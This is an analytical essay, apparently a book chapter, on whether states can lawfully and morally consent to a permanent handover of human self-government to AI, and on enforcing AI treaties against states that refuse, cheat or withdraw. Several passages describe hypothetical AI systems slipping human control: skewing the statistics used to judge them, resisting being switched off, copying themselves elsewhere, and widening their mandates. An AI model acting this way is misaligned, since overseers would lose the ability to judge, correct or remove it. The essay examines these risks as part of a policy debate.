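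The UN's refugee agency counts about 4.4 million people who have no nationality or whose nationality is uncertain, and believes the true number is higher. Many are Rohingya, whom Myanmar's citizenship law excludes. Stateless people usually cannot vote anywhere, and no government has a duty to speak for them abroad. All 193 UN member states could ratify a treaty handing the future to AI without any of the officials involved being accountable to stateless people.

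Other groups have a state but do not think of it as theirs. More than 30 million Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. In 2017, 93 per cent of voters in Iraq's Kurdish region backed independence, but no government recognised the result. Those four states could each consent to a handover on behalf of their Kurdish citizens. The Kurds would have no veto of their own, even though they are three thousand times as numerous as the people of Tuvalu, which would have one.

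Indigenous peoples, who number 476 million by UN estimates, have a stronger formal claim. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls for states to consult them to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws that may affect them. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments often read it as a duty to consult rather than to obtain agreement. Even on that reading, a state that ratified a handover without consulting them would be disregarding the declaration.

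Most of these claims rest legally on the right of self-determination. Two human rights treaties of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, share the same Article 1. Under it, "all peoples" have this right, and so may "freely determine their political status", pursue their own development and dispose of their natural wealth. Nobody may deprive them of their means of subsistence. Governments that have joined the treaties must promote the right, including in territories they administer.

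The article does not define a people. States have accepted that colonies could choose independence, but they have been much less willing to give minorities within their own borders that choice. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court considered whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, and held that a people normally exercises self-determination inside its existing state, by taking part in government on equal terms. For a group like the Kurds, then, the law may offer no right to independence, only a right to participate in government, which a permanent handover to AI would take away.

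The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, so a government's agreement does not automatically exercise it. The International Court of Justice applied this distinction to the Chagos Islands in 2019. Britain had separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, with the agreement of the colony's elected ministers, and later removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base. The court advised that the ministers' agreement did not reflect the free and genuine will of the people, because Mauritius was still under British authority when they gave it. When Britain signed a treaty in 2025 to return the islands to Mauritius, many Chagossians complained that two governments had again decided their future without them.

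An authorising treaty could face the same objection on a much larger scale, because a government that relied on a foreign power for its AI might be no freer to refuse than the ministers of 1965 were.

### "Strong public buy-in"

Some opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, want to ask the public more directly. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), lifting the ban would require broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and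 Prince Harry.

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. According to Hardin, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone who did not support the status quo, including people who were unsure.

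The poll is good evidence that many Americans are uneasy, but weaker evidence of what they think about a handover. Someone can want scientists to establish that superintelligence is safe and welcome it once they have, and a superintelligent system could in principle remain under human control. The poll's sponsor also has a strong view on the answer. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission and that the institute had, but the poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity.

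Opinion on AI varies a good deal between countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans and a median of 34 per cent across all the countries. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. These answers give some support to state consent, since people seem to trust their own government more than someone else's. But regulating AI is very different from handing the future to it, and Pew did not ask whether people would trust their governments to do that.

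The statement does not explain how strong the buy-in must be, who must give it or how to measure it. A treaty could be more precise by requiring a referendum in every country. A simple majority on a 60 per cent turnout would not solve the problem of the 31 per cent. Denmark addresses this by requiring a constitutional amendment to win both a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of the electorate. On a 60 per cent turnout, two thirds of voters would have to vote yes. If the treaty required the support of half the electorate, 83 per cent would have to.

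Referendums are weak evidence of consent where people cannot safely vote no. In 2007 Bashar al-Assad won a referendum in Syria with more than 97 per cent of the vote. Opinion polls have the same weakness, because people who fear their government may also be afraid to answer a pollster honestly.

### Can only governments bind a whole people?

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend state consent. Only governments can bind whole populations, because they have the courts, police and tax offices to enforce what they promise, and their promises survive changes of leader. Requiring the consent of each of eight billion people would let any one of them block any decision. And if a dictator's treaties did not count, other countries could make no reliable agreements with most of the world. People everywhere are safer because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals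 and China phased out its CFCs under a treaty, although no Soviet voter had chosen the arms negotiators and no Chinese voter had approved the CFC treaty.

The defence is right about those treaties, but it uses "bind" in more than one sense. A government can make its people comply, and it can create an obligation that other states may enforce. Neither power shows that the people ought to obey. A solicitor may be the only person who can sign a contract for a client, but still needs the client's instructions before selling their house.

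Little in the arms and ozone treaties needed such instructions. They restrained governments and industries, mostly for the benefit of the people concerned, and a later government could withdraw if it judged that they no longer served that purpose. So it did not matter very much whether the signatories were elected. A ban on dangerous AI is like these treaties, and its supporters can reasonably accept a dictator's ratification without claiming that it expresses the will of the people. But a permanent handover to AI would give away something that never belonged to the government, and the people could not get it back by changing their government.

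Besson limits her defence of consent to democratic states, and Follesdal, in *The Significance of State Consent*, lists the consent of undemocratic states among the problems a better theory would have to solve. For a handover, the most obvious solution is to require both ratification by every state and a free popular vote in each, with separate votes for peoples who have no state. Governments would still bind their states, but only on their people's instructions.

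Such a rule could postpone a handover for generations, because the world has 92 autocracies, and 44 countries are becoming more autocratic while 18 are becoming more democratic. Supporters of handover would call the rule a disguised refusal. They could add that it leaves people under dictators for longer when AI might have governed them better. They may be right about that, but those people have never had a free vote on who rules them, and a permanent handover would ensure they never get one.

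## Whether states have the power to give the future away

Even if every government fairly represented its people, peoples without states also had a voice, and all of them agreed to hand the future to AI, they might still be exceeding their powers. Similarly, trustees can be honest, well chosen and unanimous but have no power to give the trust's money to a stranger, because their agreement does not enlarge the power each of them received.

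### Making laws and making lawmakers

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people delegated that power to it. They gave its members authority to make laws, "and not to make Legislators".

This limit applies to governments and leaves the people free to choose another form of government. Germany's Constitutional Court set a similar limit in 2009 when it reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon. It held that parliament could transfer many powers to the European Union, but not the power to decide what powers the Union has. It also held that only the German people could decide to dissolve Germany into a European federal state. By that reasoning, the parliaments of all 193 states could not authorise a permanent handover to AI, though referendums in all of them might.

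Locke would have objected to the referendums as well. He argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has a right to destroy himself or to take another person's life or property at will, so people cannot give a ruler such a right however many of them join together. Locke rests this partly on God's law, which many readers will not accept, but he also gives a secular reason. Someone exposed to the whims of one man who commands 100,000 others is in much greater danger than someone exposed to 100,000 men acting separately, and has no assurance that the commander's will is any better than theirs. Supporters of handover would mainly dispute the last point, since they think careful testing could provide that assurance.

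### Could a whole people do it?

Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who helped found modern international law, thought a people could transfer all its rights to a ruler. In *The Division of War into Public and Private*, a chapter of his 1625 book on war and peace, he notes that Jewish and Roman law let a person agree to become another's slave, and asks why a whole people may not likewise submit to a ruler. It might have good reasons, such as famine or the threat of destruction. The Campanians of southern Italy, desperate for protection, surrendered their city, land and temples to Rome.

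Grotius adds that people disagree about which form of government is best, so a people's right to choose one depends on their will, not on how good the choice is. He holds that if they give power away permanently, they cannot reclaim it. He quotes the emperor Valentinian, who told the soldiers who had elected him that they had been free to choose him, but that it was now up to him whether to grant their requests.

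Grotius's argument supports a people's right to give power away more than it supports their government's. According to *Sovereignty* (2021), a study of his legal ideas, he held that a people could transfer power absolutely or conditionally, permanently or for a time, and that a ruler might own the power or only have the use of it. He thought that kings who came to the throne by election or lawful succession had only the use of it, much as a tenant has the use of a farm. An elected government has less still, because voters lend it power for only a few years. Grotius and Locke would therefore agree that ministers cannot give the future away on their own authority, though they disagree about whether the people could.

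Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered Grotius in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that a man who sells himself is at least fed and housed in return, but a king lives off his subjects, so it is hard to see what a people would receive in exchange for its freedom. This objection is weaker against AI systems, which might feed and house everyone. Rousseau's reply to those who promise peace under an absolute ruler, that people also live peacefully in dungeons, applies better to AI.

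John Stuart Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery applies to permanent AI rule, even on generous terms. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that we let people run their own lives partly because a man's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose at least endurable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so the fact that he is still a slave ten years later is no evidence that he finds it endurable. Mill concludes that it is not freedom "to be allowed to alienate his freedom". If every people voted for permanent AI rule in 2040, the vote would be evidence of what they wanted then, but their obedience in 2060 would be very little evidence that they still wanted it, because they would have no alternative.

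However, many countries let adults choose sterilisation, and some let a dying patient end her life with a doctor's help, even though death rules out later choices more completely than slavery does. A defender of handover can ask why a people may not make a similarly final choice. The main difference is that the patient decides only about her own life. Mill notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. A permanent handover would affect billions of third parties, including voters on the losing side, children and everyone born later.

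### Powers that a government can take back

Locke's objection does not seem to apply to powers that a legislature can revoke whenever it likes, such as a food agency's power to decide which additives are safe. AI systems could set electricity prices or allocate hospital beds on the same terms.

Some legislatures have given away much more on the understanding that it was temporary. In 1934 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, was nearly bankrupt. Its legislature handed its powers to a commission appointed by Britain until the island could support itself again. The island's finances recovered during the Second World War, but Newfoundlanders did not vote on their future until 1948, and they got that choice back because Britain was willing to return it.

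In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years. Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and stormtroopers were in the building. By July the Nazis were the only legal party, and when the four years ran out, a parliament they had filled renewed the grant. The law had an expiry date, but the people who held the power also controlled the parliament that could end it.

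Revoking a power therefore takes a body that the delegate does not control. Its members must be able to tell when something has gone wrong, and the country must be able to manage without the delegate afterwards. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that existing institutions can meet these conditions because rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Legislators with a few staff economists can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and can replace its leaders if it has not. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months. He dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked partly because Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him regret it if he did not.

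An AI system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all of these checks at once. If a central bank is secretive, officials can still replace its governor. But officials who cannot evaluate an AI system's work cannot judge its explanations or know when to replace it, and they may be unable to enforce a decision to switch it off.

Rost also describes how a limited mandate might grow. Lawmakers may give the system a second field after it succeeds in the first, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between fields are vague. Every step could be lawful and revocable, yet a government that could remove AI from any one ministry might be unable to remove it from all of them at once.

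A country could test whether it is still able to take back the work it has delegated to AI. For a month every year, it could suspend the AI systems in each field and have people do the work, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If the country could no longer manage without the systems for that month, it would know that it had surrendered control. Delegation remains revocable, and so avoids Locke's objection, as long as the country can pass this test.

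### Claims that a government cannot waive

Individuals have claims of their own, and a government can dispose of only some of them. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, the United States ended its citizens' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and sent their claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court allowed it. But under the fourth Geneva Convention, local authorities in occupied territory cannot give up civilians' protections by agreement, and civilians cannot renounce them. Every state has ratified that convention, so every state has accepted that it has no power to waive some claims.

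Jus cogens norms set a similar limit, because Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, listed some of these norms, including the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery and torture, and the right of self-determination.

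A treaty to replace humanity by killing people would clearly be void. The crime would probably be extermination, a crime against humanity. Genocide fits less well, because its legal definition covers the destruction of national, ethnic, racial or religious groups. A peaceful surrender to AI is a harder case. It would seem to violate the right to self-determination, but peoples may use that right to give up their independence. In 1948, for example, Newfoundlanders narrowly chose to join Canada, where they got seats in parliament. The UN General Assembly accepted in 1960 that a territory could merge with another state, provided that its people joined as equals with the same right to take part in government. People who surrendered permanently to AI would have no share in government, which is a strong argument that the treaty would be void.

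The governments could answer that jus cogens also depends on states. Article 53 defines these norms as ones that the international community of states as a whole accepts, and it allows a later norm of the same rank to modify them. If all 193 states ratified a handover, they might claim to have changed the rule on self-determination. One treaty would be weak evidence of such a fundamental change, but no government would be in a good position to say so after ratifying it. The law is a real obstacle to a handover that some states oppose, but the case against a unanimous one has to rest mainly on moral arguments.

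### Borrowing another state's consent

Treaties can also help governments get around rights that their own laws protect. Deeks (2013), in *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy*, imagines that Thailand lets the United States seize a terrorist suspect there and take him abroad. Thai law forbids deporting anyone without a hearing. International law still lets the United States rely on Thailand's consent because, as in Nigeria's boundary case, a state generally need not check another state's promises against that state's own law. In real cases that Deeks cites, the United States reportedly relied on Italy's consent when it seized a suspect on the street in Milan and held him in secret detention, and Pakistan seems to have authorised American strikes on its territory without regard to the rights in its own law.

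A handover treaty could let every government get around its constitutional limits at once. Suppose several countries' constitutions forbid the police to search homes without a warrant. Their governments could sign a treaty putting one AI system in charge of security for all of them, and each could then tell its citizens that the treaty required warrantless searches. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

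Deeks proposes that a state should be able to consent only to what it could lawfully do itself, and that states relying on its consent should have a duty to check that it meets this condition. She designed the rule for the use of force and similar secret cooperation, since checking every partner's law for every treaty would be a heavy burden. The burden would be trivial for a single treaty that would permanently change who governs the world. The rule would prevent a government from consenting to the handover if its constitution forbids it to abolish elections, but it would not protect people whose constitution gives a king unlimited power.

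### Risking other people's lives

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi whose driver offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the family first, whereas Häggström complains that the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives its models may put at risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, although he warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed way to make decisions.

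Governments also impose risks of death without asking each person, for instance when they conscript soldiers. Locke accepted this, observing that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not order him to hand over a penny. The army needs obedience in battle to protect the commonwealth, and taking the soldier's money does not serve that purpose. By this reasoning, a government may risk people's lives only for the purposes for which they gave it power. A handover to AI might qualify if it were the only way to prevent a likely catastrophe, but would not if its purpose were faster economic growth.

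### People not yet born

Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would leave out future generations. Rousseau thought this defeated Grotius's argument, because even a man who could give himself away could not give away his children, whose liberty belongs to them. Until they are old enough to decide for themselves, their father may set terms for their welfare, but he cannot give them away irrevocably. An absolute government would therefore be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, but then it would no longer be absolute.

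Thomas Jefferson tried to turn this idea into a rule. He wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it but do not own it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force.

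Madison replied that some debts, such as those taken on to win independence, benefit the people who inherit them, and that laws which kept expiring would cause chaos. He suggested that people who could change a constitution but leave it in place have silently agreed to it. Most countries have sided with Madison. Americans still live under a constitution that nobody alive ratified, and few of them deny its authority.

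A defender of handover could argue that a treaty binding people who never agreed to it seems no worse than a constitution, since every constitution does the same. But later generations can amend a constitution, so their silence is some evidence that they accept it. They could not undo a permanent handover to AI, so we could not infer acceptance from their silence.

But the power to amend is a matter of degree. Jefferson foresaw the argument that people remain free if they can repeal a law, and he rejected it because factions and corrupt representatives can block a repeal that most people want. Some rules cannot be amended at all. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Even so, Germans could adopt a new constitution, and people elsewhere have replaced theirs by revolution. An unamendable clause works only while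 people are willing to enforce it, but AI systems that controlled the courts and armies would not need people's willingness to enforce their rule.

Germany's unamendable constitutional clauses also protect later generations' ability to govern themselves. A treaty authorising a permanent handover would take that ability away, so the two differ in purpose as well as strength.

Lawyers have started to treat future people as having a stake in present decisions. In 1984 Edith Brown Weiss proposed that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones and must pass it on in no worse condition than it received it. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), she extends the idea to threats from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI. She reports that at least 81 national constitutions referred to future generations by 2021, and that Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a climate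 law because it did too little to cut emissions after 2030. The court reasoned that people forced to make the delayed cuts would lose much of their freedom. A permanent handover to AI would take freedom from future people far more directly.

These protections still depend on people alive today. Brown Weiss notes that Israel and France once had official bodies to speak for future generations and no longer do. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take later generations' needs and interests into account. The declaration creates no legal duties, and the governments that made the promise would also decide whether a handover was consistent with it.

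### Being right and being in charge

Many supporters of handover would reply that consent matters less if the AI systems govern well. Joseph Raz gave this idea its most promising form in his "service conception" of authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a hiker lost in fog should follow a local guide because she wants to get down safely and he knows the path. She doesn't have to understand how he finds the way, but she needs some reason to think he is good at it.

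Rost thinks AI rule has trouble meeting this last condition. People could judge the systems by their record, but if AI systems had reshaped the whole world, there would be no comparable human-run world left to measure that record against. The systems might also be able to influence the statistics people used to judge them. They might even be the only ones able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

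This seems overstated for the most obvious outcomes, because people would notice a famine or a war. It is much more convincing for slower losses. If schools gradually stopped teaching anything that might lead children to question the arrangement, test scores could still rise. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people cannot follow because they lack the tools from reasoning they could not follow even with complete access to it. Better tools could solve the first problem, so the objection is strongest if AI systems come to reason in ways no human could follow.

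The philosopher David Estlund argues that even proven expertise doesn't give someone the right to command, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A dinner guest who cooks better than her host may offer advice, but she has no right to take over the kitchen. Rost finds a similar distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence.

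People can give an expert authority over them by consenting to it, as shareholders do when they appoint a director. Shareholders can also dismiss the director, and anyone who later buys shares gains the same power. People born after a permanent handover to AI would have no power to dismiss the systems that others had put in charge of them, even if every people had consented to the handover.

### The case that refusing decides too much as well

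A defender of handover can accept most of this and apply Rae's point, that failing to act is also a choice, to people not yet born. Governments that keep humans in power also decide the future for people who have not agreed to it. Nobody born in 2100 will have consented to nuclear weapons or to the quality of human politicians, so a decision cannot require the consent of everyone it affects.

Häggström, a severe critic of the AI companies, gives this reply some support. He grants that giving every person a veto would prohibit most large projects and halt the technological progress that has made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less should not be called "informed consent", because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström asks instead for collective democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. If every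 government were representative and all of them agreed, a defender could say that the handover had met this standard in every country.

The defender can add that human rule is dangerous too. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest risk of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help. Suppose that human rule carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, and a handover carried a single risk of 2 per cent and none afterwards. Human rule would then carry the greater total risk over any period longer than about two centuries.

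It is unclear whether future people would have grounds to complain about a handover. It would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the decision harmed them, a difficulty the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. And if this generation is a trustee, as Brown Weiss holds, it may have a duty to step aside for a better trustee.

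The defender is right that nobody can require the consent of everyone affected, but having to decide for people who cannot consent does not give someone unlimited power over them. Parents choose their children's food, school and country without asking them, yet they may not sell a child into lifelong service, even to a kind master. We also expect them to return control to the child eventually. Refusing a handover, unlike accepting a permanent one, leaves later generations free to choose.

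Parfit's problem does not remove this difference. A child born to enslaved parents may owe her existence to the slave trade, but she can still object to being a slave. The comparison with trustees also counts against a permanent handover, because a new trustee answers to the same courts as the old one, and those courts can remove the new trustee too.

The figures on extinction depend heavily on the assumption that the danger from AI ends with the handover. Häggström warns that accepting a 2 per cent risk for one new AI model means accepting it again for the next. After 35 such models, extinction would be more likely than survival. AI systems that designed their own successors might run a similar risk each time. People who waited could also use the two centuries to make both human rule and AI safer.

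The defender's best case is one in which waiting would not preserve the choice, which is the position Grotius's Campanians thought they were in. If humanity were about to destroy itself, refusing a handover would leave later generations with nothing to decide. Governments might then be justified in handing over control even though nobody had given them the power to, just as a passer-by may break down a stranger's door to put out a fire. The passer-by may not keep the house afterwards, and AI systems could likewise take only the powers needed to end the danger and hold them only until it had passed.

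## Enforcement against states that refuse, cheat or withdraw

Any treaty on AI has to deal with governments that never join, that join and cheat in secret, or that give notice and leave, as most treaties allow. These governments have promised different things, though people tend to call them all rogues. If a party cheats, the others can hold it to what it accepted. A party that leaves lawfully has kept its promise for as long as it was bound. A government that never joined promised nothing, so anyone who uses force against it needs a justification other than its consent to the treaty.

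### Force against a state that never joined

Refusing to trade with a state outside the treaty is fairly easy to justify. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot bind a non-party, but its members have no general duty to sell that state advanced chips. Bombing its data centres is harder to justify. Koplow (2016) explains in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* that the UN Charter allows a state to use force against another without its consent only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

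The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may strike first, but only if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* case, named after an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A strike on a half-built data centre would hardly meet this test. The owners might need a year to train a dangerous system, which leaves time to negotiate, and they might not intend to attack anyone. But by the time the danger met the test, a strike might be useless, because the AI could have copied itself elsewhere.

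The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, even before an attack, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. In that sense, even a state that refused an AI treaty has consented to the Council's powers. But the veto severely limits those powers. The Council could act against Paraguay, but not against the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI, or against a state that either chose to protect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states report suspected development of dangerous AI to the Council, where any permanent member could block a response to its own laboratories.

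The American financier Bernard Baruch saw this problem in 1946, when he presented the UN with a plan for international control of atomic energy. He insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to build atomic weapons, but the plan never became a treaty. Koplow revives the idea for a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Its parties would agree in advance that a new body without vetoes could authorise force against any of them that cheated. He considers the legal question close, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and lawyers generally regard its ban on force as jus cogens, but he concludes that the parties' consent would be valid. His argument applies only to states that have consented.

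Some also argue that anyone may morally stop a person who is about to harm others, whatever that person has agreed to. NATO relied on a similar argument in 1999, when it bombed Serbia to protect Kosovo's Albanians without the Council's authorisation. Koplow notes that most lawyers think such interventions have no valid legal basis, even when they succeed. They are morally justified only if the danger is grave, the evidence for it is good, and there is no gentler way to prevent it. Governments can be badly wrong about the evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq turned out not to have any.

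Self-defence, Council authority and the prevention of harm might therefore justify stopping a country outside the coalition from building an AI that could kill everyone. They do not give the coalition a right to govern that country afterwards. They also do not justify forcing a country to join a handover, because a people that refuses AI rule and keeps governing itself is not attacking anybody.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

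Force is so dangerous and hard to justify that it would be much better if states had their own reasons to join and comply. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett works out when they would. He assumes that nobody can force a state to join, that each state does what is best for itself, and that the members of a treaty do what is best for them as a group. He calls a treaty that survives under these conditions self-enforcing.

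Suppose that each state that cooperates, perhaps by cutting pollution, gives every state (including itself) a benefit of 1 at a cost to itself of 3.5. A state that cooperated alone would lose 2.5, so nobody wants to start. But if all 193 states cooperated, each would gain 189.5. When *k* states cooperate, each member gets

*k* − 3.5

and each outsider gets *k*, because it enjoys the same benefits without paying.

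The members do better as a group by cooperating than by giving up only if *k* is greater than 3.5, so a coalition needs at least four members. With four, each gets 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop cooperating, because continuing would give them −0.5 each. The state that left would then get nothing, so no member of a coalition of four wants to leave.

A fifth state would not want to join, because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. Larger coalitions lose members for the same reason, since any member can leave knowing that the others will still find it worthwhile to continue.

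| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | The members stop cooperating |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | Nobody leaves or joins |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | A member leaves |
| 193 | 189.5 | 192 | A member leaves |

The four members and 189 outsiders would gain 758 in total, about 2 per cent of the 36,574 that universal cooperation would bring.

Now suppose that outsiders pay a penalty, *p*. A member of the full treaty has no reason to leave if

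193 − 3.5 ≥ 192 − *p*

so the penalty must be at least 2.5. At exactly 2.5 a state would be indifferent, and with anything more it would prefer to stay. The same penalty works for a coalition of any larger size, because leaving always saves a member 3.5 and costs it the 1 that it gained from its own effort.

The members could try a less burdensome deterrent by threatening to abandon the treaty if any state left. The threat would not be credible, because the remaining 192 would each have to give up 188.5 to punish a state that had gained 2.5.

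A trade penalty is more believable, but it also hurts the states that impose it, and it may need many members to work. If each member's refusal to trade cost an outsider 0.025, the penalty would reach 2.5 only once 100 states had joined. Staying out would be the better choice until membership passed that number. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a global public good creates, at best, a coordination game of this kind, in which a state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied an embargo among countries that differed in fuel demand and in the environmental damage they suffered. Depending on those differences, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat of an embargo would have held the treaty together if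 outsiders had believed it, but the members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments between members sometimes solved this problem.

Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders from the Montreal Protocol. Treaties that can hold every state without penalties tend to achieve the least. In his model, all 193 states would cooperate without penalties only if the cost to each were at least 192, and each would then gain no more than 1.

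A ban on superintelligence fits the model imperfectly. When one of 193 states pollutes, each of the others loses only 1, but if one state builds an AI that nobody can control, everyone may lose everything, whatever the other 192 do. A coalition of four would be useless unless it contained every state able to build such a system. But a state that believed in the danger would have a strong reason not to build one, because it would be among the victims.

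Barrett also argues that a penalty large enough to stop members from leaving will stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes that states can see what the others are doing.

### Illegal CFC-11

For several years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not tell that someone was cheating. The Protocol had banned production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by the start of 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. By 2013 the decline had slowed instead, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, a US agency that helps monitor the atmosphere.

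| Period | World emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The global figures could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes either way, but two separate monitoring networks found the same pattern. Scientists announced the problem in 2018. They traced the winds that had carried polluted air to two monitoring sites in eastern Asia and attributed about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of two related chemicals had changed there in a similar way. Factories make CFC-11 from one and usually produce the other alongside it, so the likely cause was new production and not just leaks from old foam.

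The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the worldwide fall, though the share could be from 30 to 90 per cent. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station.

It is encouraging that the other parties never had to impose trade penalties on China, but the increase was announced about five years after it began. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, since NOAA expects the extra CFC-11 to add less than 2.5 per cent to atmospheric chlorine from long-lived gases. Five years of undetected AI development could be fatal if the worst fears about superintelligence are right. China's government was also willing to close the businesses suspected of cheating. A secret military laboratory would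 have its government's protection and would emit no gas that monitoring stations abroad could detect.

### North Korea's ninety days

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

International inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992 and found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. After they demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

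This agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years before. Many governments doubted that the withdrawal was valid, but the treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left.

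North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that the country stop testing. The resolution bound North Korea as a member of the UN, whether or not it was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017 and now has dozens of warheads by most estimates. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean shells to use in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

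The Council had the legal authority the treaty's members lacked, but used it too late. North Korea left the treaty with the reactor, plutonium and expertise it had acquired as a member. Once it had a bomb as well as artillery within range of Seoul, using force against it became far more dangerous.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried to design an agreement that a state could not leave in this way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to develop it safely, which they think could take decades.

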